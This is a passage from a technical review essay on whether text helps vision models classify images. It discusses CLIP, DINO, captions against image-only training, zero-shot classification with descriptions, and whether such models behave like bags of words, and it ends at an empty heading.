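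*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much greater loss. Its test questions combine details of a picture with facts about the particular people or things in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, answered 57.1% correctly with the image, 14.7% with a description in its place and 2.2% with the question alone. Across 21 models, replacing the image with a description lowered accuracy by about 32 points on average. The questions can depend on details that a general description may leave out, such as which person is standing on the left.

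Descriptions work better when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model scored over 75% on a set of visual reasoning problems when given captions written by larger models. The paper still advises against training on captions alone, because text cannot improve the vision encoder.

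A poor result can also come from the model that reads the descriptions, because the test measures both how well they are written and how well that model uses them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, tested a small vision-language model on questions about the layout of rooms. It scored 37.81% from photographs. When the researchers replaced the photographs with a correct map of where everything was and which way it faced, the score fell to 32.00%, roughly what guessing would give. With the same map and an instruction to reason step by step, it rose to 41.43%. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) gives examples where a related prompt, which tells a text-only model to imagine seeing the scene in a caption, leads to the right answer.

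### What text teaches about the visible world

GPT-4 could make sense of "cavy" and "rodent" only because its training had taught it about guinea pigs. There is some reason to expect that such knowledge would also help a system that does receive images. Chen and colleagues cite a study which found that people blind from birth have mental representations of colour similar to those of sighted people. Language models can also write programs that draw recognisable scenes, and other researchers have used images made this way to train vision models that then worked on real photographs.

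Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred language models for *Learning to See Before Seeing*. Most had 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and learnt from 30 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one experiment, each of 16 models learnt from a single source, such as law, food, mathematics, computer code or general web pages. The researchers then gave every language model the same vision encoder and the same further training on images, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Any differences in the results must come from the text or from chance variation between training runs.

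The team call what a language model brings to such a test its visual prior, and argue that it has two parts. A perception prior helps with noticing what is in an image and with reading text and charts, and a reasoning prior helps with science problems, counting and spatial puzzles. Across 105 models, scores on the two perception-heavy groups of tests were somewhat correlated (0.37), as were scores on the two reasoning-heavy groups (0.33). Correlations between perception and reasoning scores were very weak or slightly negative.

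These correlations are modest, and the researchers call the division a simplification. Better evidence is that the two parts improve under different conditions. The reasoning prior came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing. Scores on reasoning-heavy tests rose steadily as such text grew to about 75% of the training mix, and the trend was almost the same with three vision encoders, including two trained without captions. Text about how things look also helped, but a small amount provided most of the benefit. The best mix for visual tasks contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

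The perception prior had no such specific source. Models that had learnt from general web pages did best, perhaps because web pages mention many different things. In a further test on identifying what was present in 1,861 images, these models led most clearly on objects that filled less than 60% of the picture. Perception scores also followed no common trend across the three encoders. They fell most when the researchers removed perception exercises from the later training on images.

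Classification depends mostly on perception, but the clearest effect Han and colleagues found was that of code and mathematics on visual reasoning, which involves more than naming what is in a picture. The effects were also small. In the search for the best mix of training text, average scores ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%. Two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens of text, scored 38.64% with a mix designed to help vision and 37.32% with one designed for language.

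Someone sympathetic to Fodor might still find the result about code suggestive, because code consists of discrete symbols that combine by strict rules, and learning it helped models with pictures. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that code and the visual world share a kind of structure, such as parts within wholes. They also had models explain their answers to visual questions. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0% to 100%, the explanations became about six times longer, but the proportion that another model judged logically sound rose from 4.52% to only 9.52%. Some of the added length may be a habit picked up from code. The experiments varied what the models read and measured how they answered, but did not test whether a model that learns from symbols comes to represent pictures with symbols.

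### Parts of language models inside image classifiers

In all these experiments the language model answered in words. Other researchers have used parts of language models for tasks with no words in the input or output.

*Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) adds one block of layers from Meta's language model LLaMA to an image classifier. The researchers froze this block, keeping the weights it had learned from text, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. Accuracy improved on both ordinary photographs and corrupted or deliberately difficult ones. Further experiments indicated that the network's larger size was not the only cause. *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading* (2025) reuses a text model's weights to classify images without a separate vision encoder, and reports competitive accuracy with a small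 fraction of the usual number of parameters.

These results bear more directly on inner format than Chen and colleagues' experiment does. Nobody gave the classifier words, and the fact that guinea pigs are rodents is of little obvious use to a block of layers in the middle of an image network. The help must therefore come from how the block processes its input. The block may have a general skill that sentences and photographs both require, such as combining information from distant parts of the input. Han and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. Such a skill would not need a language-like format.

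### Do text and image models arrange the world alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that text models and image models organise the world in similar ways, and that they become more alike as they grow. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind the shadows on a cave wall. If they are right, it would be less surprising that one kind of model can help the other.

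They tested it by comparing neighbours. Take *n* images with captions, and choose one pair, number *i*. An image model's embeddings pick out the *k* images most similar to image *i*, and a text model's embeddings pick out the *k* captions most similar to caption *i*. Call these sets $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$ and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score for the pair is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

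$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If three of the ten nearest images belong to the ten nearest captions, the score for that pair is 0.3. The average over all pairs measures how well the models agree, and chance would give about *k*/*n* for *k* neighbours and *n* pairs. Han and colleagues used this measure with 20 neighbours. Agreement with vision models generally rose as they added reasoning text, peaked when it made up 75% of the training data, and fell at 100%. They suggest that a model trained only on reasoning text may lack the vocabulary to connect what it has learnt to visible things.

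*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) exposed a weakness in the measure by adding more images. Huh's team had used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so both models pick it because there is no closer match. Koepke and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.135 between text and images with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, which fell to 0.008 with 15 million pairs. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well with each other. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between text and images stayed stable. This suggests that the models share broad groupings but mostly differ in which items they place closest together.

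Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to compare how models rank all the distances between items. Longer captions improved the agreement between text and images only up to about 100 to 250 words, and it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories it reached 77–85%, so the finer structure is also partly similar.

One of Koepke and colleagues' illustrations shows why disagreement between vision and language models might matter to a classifier. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same model of car. The language model's match is more useful to someone who wants to name the car. Text may therefore be useful partly because it differs from what a vision model learns from pixels alone and reflects the differences that people bother to name. An illustration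 can't establish this, and they did not test whether text improved classification.

Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer agree better with vision models as they become more capable. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Agreement peaked at 0.143 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions but passed 0.3 with careful descriptions, compared with about 0.5 between two vision models or two language models. The link between a language model's score on a general-knowledge exam and its agreement with vision models was also clearer with careful descriptions (a correlation of 0.66), and cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length barely weakened it. Scores on a school mathematics test were not significantly correlated with agreement. But Herbst and colleagues also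 compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their results concern the broad groupings that Koepke and colleagues accept.

A high score does not require much ability with language. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany web images. It scored 0.184 on the original test, against 0.154 for a language model about 660 times larger. Their explanation is that a language model learns to predict how a text continues, and the beginning and end of a text share a style and a choice of words as well as a subject. Two separate descriptions of one scene share little except the scene, so an encoder that learns to match them can ignore the wording. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealised conditions, encoders trained in this way on images and on text must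 arrive at the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. On this account, text comes into line with vision when the encoder learns which descriptions belong to the same scene, and it could learn this without any sentence-like code inside it.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, intervened on a model's internal vectors to test whether it uses the shared arrangement when it classifies, since agreement between neighbours doesn't show that it does. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal vectors that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words, not including "dog" or "elephant", to find a rotation that lines up a text-only model's directions with those of a vision-language model. When they rotated the text-only model's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the vision-language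 model's representation of a photograph of a dog, the vision-language model answered "elephant".

The method also worked on 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never received any text. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a language model's direction for a category raised that category's score above almost all the rest. Directions from the image classifiers could also steer the language model. People had chosen the thousand categories and labelled the photographs, so the classifiers had learnt human distinctions even without the names. With that caveat, language models and image classifiers learn similar enough relations between elephants and other things that directions from one can influence the other.

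This is good evidence that a system can learn something from text that a classifier could use. It is not evidence for mentalese, because a direction for "elephant" has no parts, and a system could have a direction for every word in the dictionary and still lack binding.

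## Training a vision model on captions

Text can also shape an image classifier from the start, by providing the training signal for its vision encoder. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained this way on 400 million captioned images. The vision encoder doesn't need text after training, so whatever it gained from the captions must be in its weights. To find out what the captions contributed, researchers have to work out what the same encoder would have learnt from the same images without them.

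### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on large batches of image-caption pairs. Suppose a batch has only three: a photograph of a goldfinch with the caption "a goldfinch on a thistle", one of a sparrow with "a house sparrow on a fence", and one of a car with "a red car in the rain". The training program compares the embedding of every photograph with that of every caption, which gives nine similarities, three of them for true pairs. The contrastive loss for image *i* in a batch of *n* pairs is

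$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the closest captions dominate the sum.

Suppose the goldfinch photograph starts with a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption, 0.4 to the sparrow's and 0.1 to the car's, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The three exponentials are then about 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7. The correct caption has 72% of the total, so the loss is 0.33. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss. If the similarities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the correct caption's share rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. CLIP also calculates the loss in the other direction, comparing each caption with all the images.

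The loss pushes the image away from each wrong caption in proportion to that caption's share of the total, so at the start the push away from the sparrow's caption is about twenty times stronger than the push away from the car's. The batch therefore teaches the encoder most about things it still confuses, as long as their captions differ. If both birds had the caption "a small bird", their captions would have the same vector, and nothing in this batch would teach the encoder to tell a goldfinch from a sparrow.

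Training on images alone can use the same formula, as Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* In SimCLR, a self-supervised method, an altered version of the photograph takes the place of the caption, and the encoder has to match it to the original rather than to versions of the sparrow or the car. It can do this using anything visible, including the thistle. If the batch happens to contain another photograph of a goldfinch, SimCLR treats it as a wrong answer and pushes the two goldfinches apart, whereas captions that both say "goldfinch" would tend to bring them together. (DINO avoids this problem by having no wrong answers. It trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another version of the same image.)

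### Captions or more pictures?

CLIP's success did not show that captions were responsible, because CLIP had also learnt from far more images than the original DINO. According to *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, CLIP went through its 400 million images 32 times, while DINO went through 1.28 million images 300 times. CLIP therefore had about 300 times as many different images, and processed about 33 times as many in total.

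Researchers had noticed this problem by 2022. CLIP was known for its robustness: it stayed fairly accurate on photographs unlike those in standard tests. Santurkar and colleagues report that Alex Fang and others compared CLIP with an ordinary classifier that learnt from labels on the same pool of Flickr photographs. The classifier was about as robust, so Fang's team concluded that the choice of images mattered more than the language.

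Santurkar and colleagues compared CLIP's method with SimCLR, using the same images and the same type of vision encoder. They fitted linear probes for twelve other classification datasets. The first comparison used about 120,000 photographs from COCO, where paid annotators had written five careful captions for each picture. Average accuracy was 56.0% for SimCLR, which used no captions, and 57.5% for CLIP's method with one caption per image. The latter rose to 61.3% when the program picked one of the five captions each time it used an image.

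Ordinary web captions were much less useful. On 100,000 Flickr photographs captioned only with their users' titles, caption training scored 34.7% and image-only training scored 55.5%. People rarely describe what is visible in their photographs, so their titles may contain little information about the images. When a captioning model wrote new captions for the Flickr photographs, the accuracy of caption training rose to 54.8% with one caption per photograph and 58.8% with five. More data also helped. With 500,000 Flickr photographs and their original titles, caption training scored 58.8% and image-only training scored 55.4%.

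SimCLR, by contrast, gained little from extra images, and Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption could help more than any number of extra images. But they used a fairly small network and at most two million images per dataset, and later work with billions of images gave a different result.

### The same ten million images

Liu and colleagues made the comparison with newer methods. They trained a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a large web collection. Both vision encoders had the same design and went through the images 20 times, but only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes then gave these accuracies:

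| Test | With captions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad categories) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| New photographs of ImageNet's categories | 53.0% | 53.5% |

Captions made almost no difference on ImageNet, including on the new photographs, which agrees with Fang's result about robustness. They raised accuracy by over 20 points for cars and 9 points for birds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision is especially helpful for telling similar categories apart. However, on flowers, another fine-grained test, the image-only model did slightly better. This may be because online car advertisements nearly always give the make and model, while people often post pictures of flowers without naming the species. Liu and colleagues did not check how often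 their captions included these names.

They also looked for pairs of images that one model placed close together and the other placed far apart. CLIP tended to group images by object type or visible writing, and DINO by colour and style. This would help to explain the result for cars, since two red cars of different makes may look more alike than a red and a blue car of the same make, and nothing in image-only training particularly favours make over colour.

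The experiment is small by current standards and compares only one model of each kind. The two-point difference on flowers may be due to chance, though the difference on cars is unlikely to be.

### Billions of images without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained image-only models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images, using the method of DINOv2, DINO's successor. They also trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with captions. They tested the models mainly by connecting each vision encoder to a language model and asking questions about pictures. The smallest image-only model scored 49.0% on average, against 52.3% for the CLIP model of the same size. At 7 billion parameters, the image-only model scored 53.9% and the CLIP model 53.0%.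 CLIP had stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. When the largest image-only model processed 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, its score rose to 55.2%.

On ImageNet, a linear probe on this last model reached 86.5%, compared with 86.4% for the best captioned model from the MetaCLIP project, whose images Fan's team used. This comparison is less well controlled, because the captioned model was smaller and had processed 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Another captioned model, Google's SigLIP 2, reached 87.5% after processing many more pairs. Still, image-only training did not stall as Santurkar's results had suggested it would.

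The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) concludes from Fan's results that visual representations "do not need language supervision". This is reasonable for the abilities Fan and colleagues measured, but they did not test recognition of car models or bird species, where Liu and colleagues found the clearest benefit from captions.

In *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024) fitted linear classifiers to several frozen encoders using ten examples per category. DINOv2 did slightly better than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on ImageNet (77.0% against 75.6%) and on breeds of cats and dogs (94.2% against 92.2%), but much worse on car models (76.8% against 92.7%). This is not a controlled comparison, because DINOv2 had learnt from 142 million images and OpenCLIP from over a billion. But a shortage of cars probably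 does not explain DINOv2's poor score, because its developers had used a standard set of car photographs to find a million similar ones for its training data. The result for pets again shows that captions do not help with every fine-grained task.

### How text chose the pictures

Captions determined which images Fan's image-only models were trained on, although the models did not receive the captions themselves. The 2 billion images came from MetaCLIP, an attempt to reconstruct how OpenAI assembled CLIP's data. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) started with a list of 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. They kept an image only if its caption contained at least one entry from the list, which removed about half of the English captions.

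They then limited how often common entries could occur. In their pool of 1.6 billion pairs, "photo" appeared 54 million times, and 3.2% of the entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches. They sampled about 20,000 pairs for each common entry and kept every pair for the rare ones. A picture of an unusual bird is therefore much more likely to stay in the collection if its caption names the bird.

This selection makes a large difference to caption-trained models. Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on different selections. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 54.1% with unselected pairs, 57.4% with English captions only, 60.8% after matching captions to the list and 65.5% after limiting the common entries. Part of the gain may come from better captions rather than better images, so the figures do not show how much an image-only model would benefit. Fan and colleagues left training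 on uncurated images to future work, but they found that image-only models trained on ImageNet alone were worse and did not improve with size. Such models evidently depend on a wide variety of images.

Liu's comparison may have the same problem. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of DataComp filtered its images using CLIP, which scores how well an image and its caption match. If this filtering applied to the 10 million images Liu used, then a model trained on language helped select the image-only model's data.

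Developers can choose training images without using captions. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that balancing captions does not guarantee a balanced set of pictures, especially when a caption says only "click to enlarge" or "Certified pre-owned 2018". Its method also sorts the images into clusters by appearance and samples from each. DINOv2's developers avoided captions by starting from existing image datasets and searching for similar pictures. But nearly four-fifths of the resulting collection came from ImageNet or from searches based on it. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, so a public language still influenced which things appeared in the pictures.

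A model trained without captions can still learn from writing, because words also appear inside images, on signs, labels and charts. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to pick out the 1.3% of their images that contained charts, tables or documents, and trained an image-only model on these alone. Its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, above the 36.1% of a CLIP model trained on the full collection. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) studies what image models learn about relations between words without language supervision.

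Fan's comparison is still fair, because the captioned and image-only models had the same images. Captions may be unnecessary as a training signal for many purposes, but the result doesn't show that a vision model would do as well if language had played no part in choosing its images. Selecting images by caption also leaves a lot for the model to work out. It can ensure that the collection includes many cars of many makes, but an image-only model isn't told which cars share a make.

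### Choosing pairs and drawing attention to parts

Captions can indicate which images belong together without the vision encoder having to match any text. In 2023 Mohamed El Banani and colleagues proposed a method that pairs each image with the one whose caption is most similar, and trains the vision encoder to give the two images similar embeddings. Two photographs of goldfinches can form a pair even if one shows the bird in flight and the other shows it on a feeder. The researchers reported that their method beat all the image-only methods they compared it with.

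Puniani, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Language Guidance*, tried to reproduce the result with a smaller network and 2.8 million images from the discussion site Reddit. They found less benefit, with linear probes averaging 64.1% accuracy across ten datasets for ordinary SimCLR and 63.8% with language guidance. Accuracy on some individual datasets changed much more. It rose from 27.3% to 38.5% on bird species and from 61.2% to 66.7% on dishes of food, but fell from 36.0% to 32.4% on aircraft and from 94.2% to 89.8% on satellite images. Reddit users may well name the bird or dish in a picture they post, which fits Liu's results, but the fall for aircraft shows that language guidance does not always help with similar-looking categories.

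When only five examples per category were available, guidance did help on average, raising accuracy from 65.8% to 69.7%. The guided models also began to overfit early, getting worse on new images as training continued, so Puniani and colleagues used the guided SimCLR model from the ninth of 25 rounds. They blamed vague and inaccurate captions for part of the trouble. Captions from another model raised a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.0% to 72.7%, but barely changed the average over the ten datasets.

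They also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a model's answer. Language guidance did not noticeably change how well these maps matched the outlines of objects. Kibria and Lafond's study of birds, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), did find a difference. It compared two encoders that had already learnt from ImageNet. One then learnt to name 200 bird species. The other learnt to help a language model write captions, using examples that described the birds' appearance but never gave the species, such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak". Finally, both encoders trained on the species labels.

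The encoder that had learnt from captions relied less on the background than the other encoder did. The background's share was 61% rather than 69% by one method of making saliency maps, and 56% rather than 61% by another. The caption-trained encoder also gave slightly more weight to parts such as the beak and wings, and its confidence fell faster when the researchers covered the areas that mattered most to its classification. It was no more accurate, at 84.7% against 85.7%, but the other encoder had an advantage in accuracy because it had trained on the species labels in both stages. Kibria and Lafond found similar differences in background use with cats and dogs, and with a larger encoder.

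This experiment compares captions with category labels, so it does not show what captions add to training on images alone. It does suggest that captions can direct an encoder towards the features that people mention. But an encoder could learn to rely on beaks without having a separate symbol for BEAK that it can combine with other symbols, and a saliency map cannot show whether it has one.

### Names without grammar

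If captions help mainly with categories that look alike, the reason may simply be that people give those categories different names. When one car is captioned "Honda" and another "Toyota", the contrastive loss rewards the encoder for finding whatever distinguishes them, even if it is only a badge or the shape of a headlight. This matters less for ordinary ImageNet categories, such as crabs and necklaces, because they are easy to tell apart by appearance.

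To help a model classify what it sees, a name needs only to mark the distinction and doesn't have to be part of a sentence. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this directly with SuperClass, a model with no text encoder. A program breaks each caption into words and pieces of words, discards their order, and uses them as labels. The vision encoder learns to predict which labels go with the image, with rarer ones counting for more. The captions "a red car beside a blue van" and "a blue car beside a red van" therefore produce the same labels.

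SuperClass did as well as OpenCLIP or better when both trained on the same collection and processed 13 billion images. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 85.0% for SuperClass and 83.9% for OpenCLIP. With ten examples per category, SuperClass scored 92.6% on car models and OpenCLIP scored 92.7%, far above DINOv2's 76.8%. SuperClass discards word order and receives each word only as a numbered label, so the large advantage on cars requires neither word order nor the words' meanings.

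*SuperCLIP* (2025) adds this word-prediction task to CLIP's usual training, on the grounds that CLIP often overlooks details in captions. Predicting individual words is meant to capture details that matching whole captions can miss.

A text encoder that already understands language well also seems to add little. Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with Vicuna, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters. A VLM using the resulting vision encoder scored 40.5% on average, compared with 41.4% for ordinary CLIP. They did not repeat the classification tests, and Vicuna's vectors may simply be poorly suited to matching captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from a language model raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on labelled images from 58.7% to 65.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A larger language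 model raised it only to 65.9%.

Names probably explain only part of the benefit of captions. COCO's annotators were told not to use proper names, yet in Santurkar and colleagues' experiment their captions raised accuracy on car models from 31.5% to 35.8%. The researchers also replaced the human captions with artificial ones built from lists of the objects in each picture. With one caption per image, complete and consistent lists did better than human sentences (59.2% against 57.5%). With five captions per image, the human sentences did better (61.3% against 59.3%). People evidently mention something useful that object lists leave out. It may be colours, actions or settings, which individual words can convey, or it may be how the objects are arranged.

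Huang and colleagues consider SuperClass limited because it ignores word order and relations between objects. That would matter for a task that depends on them, but sorting cars by model does not. SuperClass can sort cars as well as CLIP, even though its captions, without word order, don't indicate whether the car or the van was red.

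## Using names and descriptions as the classifier

After training, CLIP's text encoder can turn category names into a classifier without labelled photographs. The user types the names, and perhaps descriptions, and these words determine how the system sorts the images. Researchers can therefore keep the model fixed, shuffle the words or replace them with gibberish, and measure how much accuracy depends on the meaning and structure of the text.

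### From three names to a classifier

Suppose the user wants to sort photographs into hens, goldfinches and cars. The text encoder turns "a photo of a hen" and the two matching phrases into embeddings $t_k$, one for each category *k*. The vision encoder turns a photograph into an embedding $v$. The system then picks the category with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert}$$

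Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors means that only their directions count. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the photograph be (4, 3), "hen" (12, 5), "goldfinch" (5, 12) and "car" (0, 5). For "hen", the top of the fraction is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63 and the bottom is 5 × 13 = 65, so the similarity is 0.97. "Goldfinch" gets 0.86 and "car" gets 0.60, so the answer is "hen".

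If every vector has length 1, the similarity is $v \cdot t_k$. This is the formula for a linear probe without the added constant, except that the weights come from the category's name instead of labelled examples.

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP in this way on more than 30 datasets. The method fails when the text encoder cannot interpret the names. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP reached only 3% accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose categories have scientific names such as *Cristidiscoidea*. Replacing each name with visual words, chosen using a few images of the category, raised accuracy to 7.25%.

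### Describing a hen

A name leaves out most of what people know about how a thing looks. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 which features help to recognise each category in a photograph. Their program attached each answer to the name, giving phrases such as "hen, which has two legs" and "hen, which has a red comb". The score for category *k* is the average similarity between the photograph and the category's *n* descriptions:

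$$s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(v, d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the embedding of description *i*. If a photograph scores 0.24 for the legs and 0.32 for the comb, the hen's score is 0.28. Long grass that hides the legs would lower the score without ruling out a hen.

With a small CLIP model, descriptions raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet and from 43.8% to 48.9% on satellite images, but only from 52.0% to 52.6% on bird species. Descriptions also helped with things that became known after CLIP's training. Menon and Vondrick added five pictures of the word game Wordle to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Searching with descriptions placed all five among the ten best matches, while searching with the name placed none there.

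Menon and Vondrick describe their idea as using "language as an internal representation for visual recognition". This sounds like Fodor, but the sentences are in English, and little of their structure survives the calculation. With vectors of length 1, averaging the similarities is the same as averaging the text embeddings first:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v \cdot d_i = v \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\Big)$$

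The method averages the embeddings of the language model's sentences about each category into one list of numbers, so grammar can affect the classification only through the individual sentence embeddings.

The gain on ImageNet also depended on a weak baseline. OpenAI had written 80 templates for CLIP's prompts, and averaging over these gave 63.4% accuracy without any descriptions, slightly more than descriptions gave with a single template. Adding descriptions to all 80 templates raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on model size.

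### Random words in place of descriptions

If averaging over many phrases is what helps, the phrases may not need to make sense. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". They kept the category name in every phrase. Average accuracy over eight datasets was as follows:

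| Text added to the category name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the category | 58.56% |
| One random set of descriptions, the same for every category | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The category's own descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.55% |
| Another category's descriptions | 55.03% |
| A broad type, as in "a food: a waffle" | 58.96% |

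Adding gibberish to the names worked as well as adding descriptions. Roth and colleagues say this is because each addition shifts the name's embedding slightly, and the average of the shifted embeddings is more reliable than any one of them. Shuffling the words lowered the score by about one point, but results varied by nearly that much between random shuffles.

The text encoder does respond to what the words mean, however. Swapping descriptions between categories lowered accuracy below what the name alone achieved. Adding text can also raise accuracy by clarifying what a name refers to, as the result for broad types shows. "Boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, and a single word for the type of thing settles which. On satellite images, whose categories have vague names such as "Industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%.

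### Taking the name away

Every phrase in these experiments contained the category name, which may have hidden what the descriptions contributed. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues therefore removed the name from the descriptions in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024). When the name also had no weight in the final score, accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories was 11.65% with a language model's descriptions and 0.08%, about the same as guessing, with randomly assigned ones. So the descriptions contain information about the categories, though far less than the names, which gave about 62% accuracy.

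Ma and colleagues then used sample photographs to find the descriptions that best separated similar categories, and accuracy rose to 50.10%. This figure overstates what descriptions can do alone, because the method first uses the names to shortlist three categories for each image. Adding five selected descriptions to a single use of the name provides better evidence. This raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8% on bird species and from 43.1% to 47.2% on textures, but by less than one percentage point on ImageNet.

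Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, compared names and descriptions on datasets of similar-looking categories. With a larger CLIP model, accuracy on bird species was 62.6% with names, 64.0% with names and descriptions, and 19.8% with descriptions alone. For car models, the figures were 72.1%, 74.3% and 12.1%. Accuracy fell least for dishes of food, from 78.7% with names to 65.0% with descriptions alone, perhaps because describing a dish usually means naming its ingredients. In a similar comparison on ImageNet photographs, *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that removing category names lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points, about ten times as much as removing or changing the adjectives.

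Part of the problem is that CLIP is poor at checking whether a description fits a picture, which limits how much descriptions can help it. Baron and colleagues gave it photographs of birds, each with six descriptions that differed only in colour, such as "a bird with red wings". It chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. For the shapes of parts it scored only 23%, while a version of GPT-4 that accepts images scored 81%.

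### The horse and the grass

A more direct test of grammar uses two captions with the same words. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed models a picture and asked them to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 63% of the time on relations like this one, and 62% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, for example by calling a crouched cat open and an open door crouched. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP picked a normal caption over four scrambled versions of it 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

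Models that do this badly can still be good at finding the right caption for a picture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in the captions of 5,000 images. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of the images with the original captions and 34% with the shuffled ones. It lost about a third of its correct answers, which is more than the "marginal" loss the researchers describe in these tests. But 34% is still remarkable for scrambled text with thousands of images to tell apart.

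Their explanation is the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for telling a caption from the others in its batch. Those captions nearly always contain different words, so a model can succeed while treating each caption as an unordered bag of words. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *A Fistful of Words*, had already trained models on such bags. They left a tenth of their three million captions intact. In the rest they shuffled the words, deleted the most common ones and kept at most four. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 30.1%, compared with 29.5% for a model trained on intact captions. However, accuracy fell on some other datasets, including food and scenes, and the text encoder had already learnt from ordinary sentences. The result is still consistent with the later success of SuperClass, which learns from captions without any word order.

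If shuffled captions can train a zero-shot classifier, and random characters can replace descriptions when it classifies images, then grammar contributes little to its accuracy. The words serve as labels for regions of the embedding space that CLIP learnt to associate with certain kinds of picture, and the word "hen" is mostly enough to identify the right region without a sentence around it.

The text encoder may nevertheless record more structure than CLIP uses when it compares text with images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) states this finding in its title. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, cite work in which a single linear transformation recovered from CLIP's text embeddings which attribute belonged to which object. The embeddings must therefore record more than which words occur.

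### "A dog" and "no dog"

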